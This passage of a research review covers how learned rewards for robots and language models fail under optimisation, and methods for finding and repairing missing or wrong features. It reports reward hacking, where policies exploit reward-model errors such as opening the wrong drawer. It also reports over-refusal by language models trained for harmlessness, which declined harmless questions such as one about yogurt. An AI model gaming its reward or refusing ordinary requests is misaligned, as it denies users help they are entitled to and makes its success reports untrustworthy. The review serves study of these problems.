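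They also proved how much damage errors can do:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s

The gain is how much better the selected plans are than the average plan. In the worst case, the learned reward overestimates this gain by σₑ × s, where σₑ is the spread of the reward's errors across the available plans and s measures how strongly the planner favours some plans over others. The value of s is 0 if the planner weights all plans equally, and √255, or about 16, if it picks the best of 256. With an error spread of 0.5, picking the best of 256 could therefore make the predicted gain too high by about 8. Harder optimisation can thus turn small errors into large losses.

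A learned reward's errors therefore matter only on the plans the planner considers. A reward model trained on 500 programmed drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own plans. Using half of those 500 labels on the planner's behaviour raised the true return from 504 to 834. New labels don't always solve the problem, however, as Tien and colleagues had tried something similar over 50 rounds without success. Optimisation doesn't always do harm either. In a window-opening task, planning with the learned reward worked better than not searching at every amount of data.

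*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a large pre-trained model that scores robot videos against an instruction, by using it as the reward to train a policy to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the true measure of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials to 24% after training with Robometer, and to 10% after training with the true reward.

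An engineer who checked only accuracy and success would have missed this. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random success above a random failure. It was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures, barely better than guessing. Those made up about 17% of all failures, and the model easily recognised most of the rest:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

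The average Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. When optimisation is weak, any outcome that scores above the average of the attempts it can replace becomes more common. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above that average, so both replaced ordinary failures during training. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict whether wrong-object failures would increase in nine studies, and made seven of the predictions before training. All nine were correct.

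### Reward models for language models

Language models can exploit similar errors. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model learned to pick the odd one out of five foods. If the other four were always fruit, it could succeed in training by picking whatever was not a fruit. On other kinds of food, it often did no better than chance.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in which language models trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another reward model penalised them. Such errors may come from how developers collect the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines datasets in which people judge some prompts for helpfulness and others for harmlessness,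 so the type of prompt correlates with the standard people apply.

Developers still judge reward models mainly by how accurately they rank pairs of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this can mislead if the benchmark's responses differ from those of the language model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that held-out accuracy is not enough. A better score doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, in 12 simulated control tasks, reward models with markedly different prediction scores led to policies of similar quality.

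### From comparisons to demonstrations

Most of these experiments used comparisons. Maximum-entropy IRL has a partial safeguard that learning from a fixed set of comparisons lacks. It lowers the reward of a lawn that the planner crosses and the drivers avoid, and it would likewise lower the reward behind the head if the planner moved the spoon there. With comparisons alone, the network may finish training before anyone finds out what behaviour its reward produces.

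The safeguard works only in the scenes used for training, so it wouldn't correct a reward that penalises the end of the table where the laptop always sits. It is also weaker when a method estimates the planner's visits from a limited sample of trajectories, because it corrects the reward only at places in the sample. According to *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), deep IRL tends to overfit to irrelevant parts of the state when it has little data. Demonstrations may also be less varied than the comparisons in Tien and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from expert to random behaviour.

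A learned reward can also fail when it is used to train a new policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their method recovered rewards that could train policies even after the dynamics changed. But *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards from conventional IRL algorithms consistently failed to produce an optimal policy from scratch, even in the original environment. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures in rewards learned from comparisons. They point out that researchers can miss the problem if they evaluate only the policy trained alongside the reward. The failures probably occur because a new policy starts out clumsy and visits states that the old one had stopped visiting, where later updates may have distorted the reward.

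### Would pre-trained features remove the distractors?

Pre-training can keep a distractor out of the reward by leaving it out of the features. If the reaching arm's reward used a frozen feature for distance to the target and none for joint speed, no choice of weights could make it reward spinning. Pre-training could also supply a feature that the network didn't learn from comparisons, such as "has just scratched the itch".

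The form of the feature also matters. In the feeding example, suppose the robot learns weights from recordings of approaches from the front, and any weight the data don't affect stays at zero.

| Frozen features | Learned reward | Reward at the mouth | Reward 15 cm behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance d | −d | 0 | +15 |
| Distance in front and distance behind, separately | −(distance in front) | 0 | 0 |
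| Absolute distance \|d\| | −\|d\| | 0 | −15 |

All three rewards would get the same perfect test score. With signed distance, the robot goes behind the head, and no weight on that feature can make the mouth the best position. With two separate distances, the reward is no higher at the mouth than at the back of the head. Only absolute distance makes the mouth the best position, because whoever built or trained that feature had already decided that both directions are equally bad.

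Pre-training can lock in a mistake. Robometer had learned from a large collection of robot data, yet it could recognise that a robot was opening a drawer but not reliably tell which one. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several networks learned a feature for closeness to a laptop in a scene that also contained a cup. When they learned only from corrections to the robot's movement, they all gave high values around the place where the laptop and cup had started, rather than around the laptop itself. One network did learn the right feature, but only from data in which the laptop moved. If an engineer had frozen one of the faulty features and fitted a weight to it, the robot would keep avoiding that part of the table after the laptop had gone. Fine-tuning the feature could correct it, but only with demonstrations in which the laptop is somewhere else.

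## How can a missing or wrong feature be found and repaired?

If a robot keeps avoiding an empty patch of table after someone has taken the laptop away, it needs a different feature, which more recordings of the old scene will not provide. The robot or the person must first detect the problem, and the right repair depends on its cause. The robot may lack the feature, have the feature but lack the right weight for it, or measure something that only happened to correlate with it.

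### What a repaired feature set should match

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose that a robot's features should match the ones a person uses to judge its behaviour. They call this match representation alignment. If φ_H stands for the person's features and φ_R for the robot's, they measure alignment as

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

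The sum runs over all possible situations. F is a linear map, so it rebuilds each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term lowers the score for anything the person considers that no such weighted sum can recover. The second term lowers it for every feature the robot uses, because unnecessary features make spurious correlations more likely. The designer chooses λ to balance the two terms.

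This standard is stricter than predicting what a person does, because it covers situations that nobody has recorded. In the sunny house, where brightness and warmth always coincided, a single feature that averages the two predicts every choice of seat. If only those seats counted, it would score better than two separate features because it is shorter. But the averaged feature is 0 for the bright, cold seat in the air-conditioned house, so the best linear map returns (0, 0) for a seat whose brightness and warmth are (1, −1), an error of 2. Two separate features have no error and carry an extra penalty of λ, so they score better whenever λ is below 2.

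Bobu and colleagues require a linear map because a more complicated one would take many labels to learn, and they want teaching to take little effort. A robot that has only the positions of a cup and a laptop therefore scores poorly, because no weighted sum of the positions gives the distance between the two objects. Bobu and colleagues also want people to be able to understand the features. After reviewing more than 100 papers, they conclude that better-structured representations are better aligned but always take more human effort.

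Experimenters can compute ψ only for a simulated person whose features they programmed, so with a real person, a robot has to look for indirect signs that its features are wrong.

### When no known feature explains a push

One sign of a missing feature is a correction that makes little sense in terms of the features the robot has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther away from her. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from her. Her push also changes the arm's height a little, so an ordinary learner would infer that she cares about height.

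Tracking uncertainty over the weights does not prevent this mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such methods compare the known rewards with each other but don't check whether any of them is right. The remedy is to estimate β, the reliability of the person's choices, separately for each correction. β is high when the known features explain the correction well. When it is low, the person seems to have acted almost at random, and the robot can treat this as a sign that they may have had something else in mind.

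A simple version of the calculation compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose that pushing costs the person effort c‖u‖², and that among pushes with the same effect on the known features they choose noisily rationally, preferring less effort. For small pushes, the most likely value of β is then

β = m / [2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

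where m is the number of independent directions in which someone can push without changing any known feature. The difference in the denominator is the effort that the known features cannot account for.

In an invented example, the robot's only known feature is its height above the table. That leaves two horizontal directions, so m is 2, and c is 1.

| What the person is doing | Push down | Push sideways | Unexplained effort | Estimated β |
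|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the arm, with a slight wobble | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Moving the arm away from themselves | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Lowering the arm, but slipping sideways | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.11 |

Moving the arm away and slipping sideways give the same β, although only the first involves a missing feature, so a clumsy correction can look exactly like an unexplained preference. So can a push from someone who has to reach around an obstacle, or a push whose effect on the path the robot models poorly. Repeated corrections should help to tell these cases apart, because slips vary in direction while someone who wants more distance keeps pushing the same way.

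The test also misses some faults. If the arm can only get away from the laptop by going down, a push away from the laptop looks like an efficient push towards the table, so β is high. In the cup example, fitting one weight to path length also gave perfect predictions, so checking the model's fit would not have revealed the fault.

A robot with a low estimate of β can avoid unintended learning by changing its weights less. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* reports that this reduced unintended learning in a study where people corrected a robot arm in person. The later paper extends the approach to demonstrations. But changing the weights less does not add the missing feature. In Bobu and colleagues' method based on feature traces, the robot asks for traces once it detects that its feature set is incomplete.

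### Telling the network what to ignore

End-to-end networks tend to have the opposite problem, since they receive every measurement and may use the wrong ones. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues get help from a sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop". They give GPT-4o this instruction and a description of the state, and it returns a mask, a list with m_j = 1 for each number that matters and m_j = 0 for each that doesn't. The reward network then trains on demonstrations with an additional loss:

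L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − m_j) × |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

If adding noise to a number that the mask marks as irrelevant changes the reward by 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3, so training pushes the network to ignore that number. If the mask is wrong, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh it. Setting those numbers to zero would be simpler, but a single error in the mask would then remove useful information completely.

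In the experiments, a robot handed over a mug, and 19 numbers described the state of the robot's hand, the person, the laptop and the table. Simulated people liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences. One network learned to produce the reward for any instruction. It ranked new trajectories at least as well as the same network without masks at every level of complexity the team tried. The network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable accuracy. Zeroing out the masked numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks.

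People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares their demonstration with the shortest path and proposes possible full instructions. These included the right one 76.4% of the time. The next table shows the effect on the masks.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
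| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks, but it may also have removed a few relevant ones. Removing a relevant number is the worse error because it trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about. On new preferences, masks combined with clarified instructions gave a win rate 21.4% higher than the unmasked network had with ambiguous instructions. This estimate is favourable because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

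Another experiment used 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot. When the learned reward was used to choose among recorded trajectories, the gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 44.8% smaller than with the unmasked network. With perfect masks, the gap was 59.4% smaller.

A mask can't make the network use a relevant input. For "Stay away from the laptop", the positions of both the hand and the laptop are relevant. If the laptop never moves in training, the network can ignore every irrelevant input, as the mask requires, and still learn to avoid a fixed place on the table. Hwang and colleagues varied the objects' positions, which makes this shortcut less useful.

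A person can also supply the mask directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features drove their choice between two options, and treat any feature left out as irrelevant. The algorithm then swaps the values of the irrelevant features between the options and keeps the answer the same. If someone chooses a large red cube over a small blue one because of its size, the algorithm adds a comparison in which a large blue cube beats a small red one. With three unmentioned features, one answer yields seven added comparisons. These break the correlation that misled the cube-handling robot, and learning took fewer comparisons in tasks about choosing mushrooms and flights. But the added comparisons are wrong if the person forgot to mention a feature that mattered.

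### Features that the demonstrations left vague

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations say little about it. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, although they do care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(τ) + … + β_k w_k Φ_k(τ))

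A feature the person doesn't care about (w = 0) produces the same behaviour as one they didn't attend to (β = 0), because β and w appear only as a product. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help the robot distinguish the two cases, so it has to ask the person.

The algorithm decides what to ask about from the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. When someone controls a feature carefully, its value should stay within a narrow range. To find out how narrow, the team simulates demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features and records how much each feature varies. The algorithm then picks the combination of neglected features that best explains the observed variances.

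Suppose, for example, that distance to the laptop has a variance of 1 when people attend to it and 4 when they don't. Under the chi-squared distribution that the team uses for sample variances, a variance of 3 across ten demonstrations is about 49 times as likely if the demonstrator ignored the distance as if they attended to it.

The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take this distance into account. When it fits the weights, it assumes a high β for the laptop feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. It assumes the reverse for the other features.

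In simulation, a robot carrying a cup had to consider the laptop, a person, its height and the cup's angle. After ten demonstrations that neglected one feature, up to five targeted demonstrations recovered the reward faster than demonstrations about randomly chosen features. They were still faster when the team added four irrelevant objects and used GPT-5.2 to filter them out. The advantage also remained when the first demonstrations neglected two features, though its size depended on which two.

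Twelve people then guided a real arm under three conditions. The robot either gave them no guidance, first showed them the path that scored best under its current reward, or named the neglected feature. The researchers told everyone all four objectives in advance, and the robot always named the right feature. Its reward improved by 0.021 when it named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after showing a path. On this scale, 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories, so all the changes are small.

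Most of this benefit depended on the separate β values. Without them, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the team used them in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies using them, because otherwise the robot has no information about what people attended to. Participants' behaviour partly supports this. After an explanation, they mostly reported emphasising the named feature and controlled the others less tightly, while those who saw the robot's path often guessed wrongly what it had misunderstood. Explanations did not reduce the reported workload.

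Low variance can also mislead the test. A laptop at the far edge of the table may stay at nearly the same distance from every path, whether or not anyone takes it into account. The robot would then treat distance to the laptop as a well-taught feature and never ask about it.

### Replacing demonstrations with questions

Asking for more demonstrations returns the work to a person who has already found the feature hard to demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons instead. They first summarise what the demonstrations imply about the weights as a bell-shaped distribution, then edit it in three parts:

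- For well-taught features, they keep the estimated weights and their uncertainty.
- For neglected features, they erase the estimates and treat every weight as equally likely, within a limit on the overall size of the weights.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, they concentrate the weights near zero.

The robot then asks about the pair of trajectories for which an answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the two trajectories will usually differ in those features. For example, the robot would learn little from a comparison of two paths that pass the laptop at the same distance.

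Without this editing, the robot would begin with misleading estimates and spend its first questions correcting them. In simulations with a coffee cup and with a utensil near a stove, rewards learned with editing were 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after four questions about the utensil, when the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them. If the diagnosis is wrong, the robot erases a good estimate and has to learn that weight again.

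The robot can also tell the person to focus on the neglected feature when they answer. In simulation this helped at first, but when only one feature was neglected, the learned reward later got worse. Someone who compares two paths only by their distance from the laptop never reveals how much extra tilt they would accept to stay farther from it. The method also limits the total size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grows, the others shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the feature becomes clearer, but they have not tested this.

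Another 12 people answered ten questions in each of two tasks under every combination of two conditions: whether the starting point was edited and whether the robot gave an explanation. Both the edited starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The robot received the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the effect of errors in diagnosis. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but some participants still found them constraining, and one said they would rather balance the features themselves.

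Participants reported much less physical effort than the people who had guided the real arm (3.8 versus 31.7 on the same questionnaire). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 versus 24.2), but with 12 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant.

### Changing the list in words

If the list lacks the feature, someone has to change the list itself. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does this with FLEX, a method in which GPT-4o turns a spoken or typed correction into up to three edits. For example, a user might call out "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a robot that has features for a bowl and for the height of its arm.

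1. GPT-4o judges whether the current features cover the complaint. They don't, so it adds distance to the laptop and writes the code that computes it.
2. It looks for the broader intention behind the complaint and widens the feature to electronic devices in general.
3. It checks each feature for relevance and removes the one for the bowl.

Demonstrations then set the weights. This split makes sense because a person can name the laptop directly in a sentence, while a path they demonstrate could have many explanations.

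The researchers compared FLEX with a method that can only add features, a method that starts with a long list of features and can only remove some, and a single request to GPT-4o to rewrite the list freely. They introduced faults into the feature set of a robot that crosses a grid, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too specific | Irrelevant feature | All three faults |
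|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Free rewrite | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two restricted methods performed worst when features were too specific. FLEX's advantage also grew over a series of corrections. A simulated arm carried coffee past electronics, a candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones, and new objects appeared after each of five corrections. FLEX performed well after one or two corrections and continued to do so, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

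Twelve people then watched the robot's current path next to the path it should have taken and typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher on performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended effects than the method that only adds features. Compared with the method that only removes features, they rated FLEX significantly higher only on understanding their intent.

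FLEX works best for concerns that most people share, and the researchers acknowledge that it fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. One participant in the stove study wanted the robot to stay further from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula. GPT-4o is unlikely to infer this exception from a complaint about the stove. FLEX can wrongly extend a user's worry about their laptop to their phone if the phone is waterproof. It also ignores what a sentence implies about importance, so "even further away from the laptop" doesn't change the feature's weight.

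### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can also show the robot which object matters by moving it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* introduces FERRET, which replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person rearranges the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. The recorded sequence is a feature trace that starts with a scene where the feature's value is high and ends with one where it is low.

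FERRET addresses an ambiguity in corrections to the robot's movement. In the researchers' test scene, the robot needs to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. Suppose the robot's hand starts directly above the laptop, the cup is 10 cm to the left, and a person moves either the hand or the laptop 50 cm to the right. The distances below are invented and horizontal.

| Scene | Hand to laptop | Hand to cup | Hand to where the laptop started |
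|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| After moving the hand | 50 cm | 60 cm | 50 cm |
| After moving the laptop | 50 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |

Moving the hand increases all three distances by 50 cm, so the person might want it to avoid the laptop, the cup or that part of the table. Moving the hand in other directions and from other heights adds little information, because the two objects are so close together. Moving the laptop changes only the first distance, which rules out the other two explanations. It also leaves the arm's posture, speed and path length unchanged, so none of those can explain the edit.

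FERRET can use this evidence only if the network represents the scene suitably. The researchers compared the original feature-trace network, which receives the robot's state and the coordinates of each object, with two new designs. Their relational model describes each object o by a list r_o. The list contains the hand's position relative to the object, its distance from the object's centre and outline, the object's type, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. It also contains the properties of whatever the robot is carrying. One small network g scores every object, and the model combines the scores into a feature:

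φ = softplus(T × log Σₒ exp(g(r_o)/T)), with T = 0.5

The expression in brackets is a smooth maximum. If the laptop's score is 2 and the cup's is −1, the expression equals about 2.00, so the cup has almost no influence. Softplus makes the result positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1. Because r_o contains relative positions, moving the laptop to the right changes its relative position in the same way as moving the hand to the left. The network can therefore learn from both kinds of trace and apply what it learns wherever the laptop is.

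The second design, a graph network, computes the relations itself. It represents the hand and the centre and outline corners of each object as connected points that exchange information. Connections between objects let it represent combinations such as an open cup next to a laptop. One version has two rounds of exchange, and another has a single round in which large or distant objects can't dominate.

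In a scene with only the laptop to consider, all the networks learned the feature from traces of the robot's movements, though one graph network needed more traces. When the traces moved the laptop instead, only the relational model learned a feature consistent with the one learned from the robot's movements. The graph networks penalised far too wide an area. The original network identified a small area above the laptop but did not learn the right values, which the researchers attribute to its limited information about the scene.

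The scene with the cup was harder. No network learned to follow the laptop from the robot's movements, and only the relational model learned to do so from the laptop's movements. The graph networks again spread the penalty too widely, and the original network didn't connect the penalty with the laptop at all. Moving the laptop provided the missing information, but a network still needed built-in relations to use it well.

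The graph networks did better in a third test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it carried an open cup. The researchers added traces with a closed cup and trained the networks to keep the feature constant along them. The graph networks came close to zero error for the closed cup. The original network receives no information about whether a cup is open, so it treated both cups alike. Learned relations therefore helped most with recognising when an object is relevant, whereas hand-built relations helped most with finding the right object.

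The researchers made all the traces themselves and ran each comparison with five random seeds. They haven't studied how ordinary users would choose between moving the robot and moving an object. They work in extended reality, where a person can safely drag a virtual laptop or swap a full cup for an empty one. The method learns a feature from these edits but doesn't yet learn its weight. The researchers suggest that people could stop moving an object as soon as the robot's motion becomes acceptable, which would show how much that feature matters compared with others.

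### What each repair needs to start with

The repairs need different things to be in place beforehand, and this affects which faults they can fix.

| Repair | What it needs | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a correction | A person who pushes competently | Pushing away from the laptop also lowers the arm |
| Masked IRL | The laptop among the inputs, and a language model that marks it as relevant | The user assumes it is obvious that the cup should stay upright and doesn't mention it |
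| Targeted demonstrations or questions | Distance to the laptop on the list of candidate features | The list leaves out the laptop, so the robot never asks about it |
| Language-guided editing | A person who can put the complaint into words, and a language model that interprets it as they do | The user wants something unusual |
| Environment edits | A person who can see which object matters, and a scene they can change | The problem is the noise of the arm |

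Providing the candidate list is demanding, and designers turned to learned features partly to avoid writing a complete one. A language model can make the list longer, but it draws on what people typically want. If the robot then filters the list with a similar model, both models could exclude the same unusual concern, and the robot would never ask the user about it.

A confidence test can detect a problem even if the missing feature isn't on any list, but it can't identify the feature, so it is well suited to triggering the other repairs. After several unexplained pushes in the same direction, the robot could ask what is bothering the person, add the feature they name, and have them move the object to check that it has understood. A few comparisons could then set the feature's weight.

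Such a sequence would still depend on the person knowing what needs correcting. In the user studies of targeted demonstrations, targeted questions and FLEX, the researchers told participants what to want or showed them the correct path. A user at home may only feel that the robot moves unpleasantly, and would have to work out the cause before naming the laptop or dragging the robot aside.
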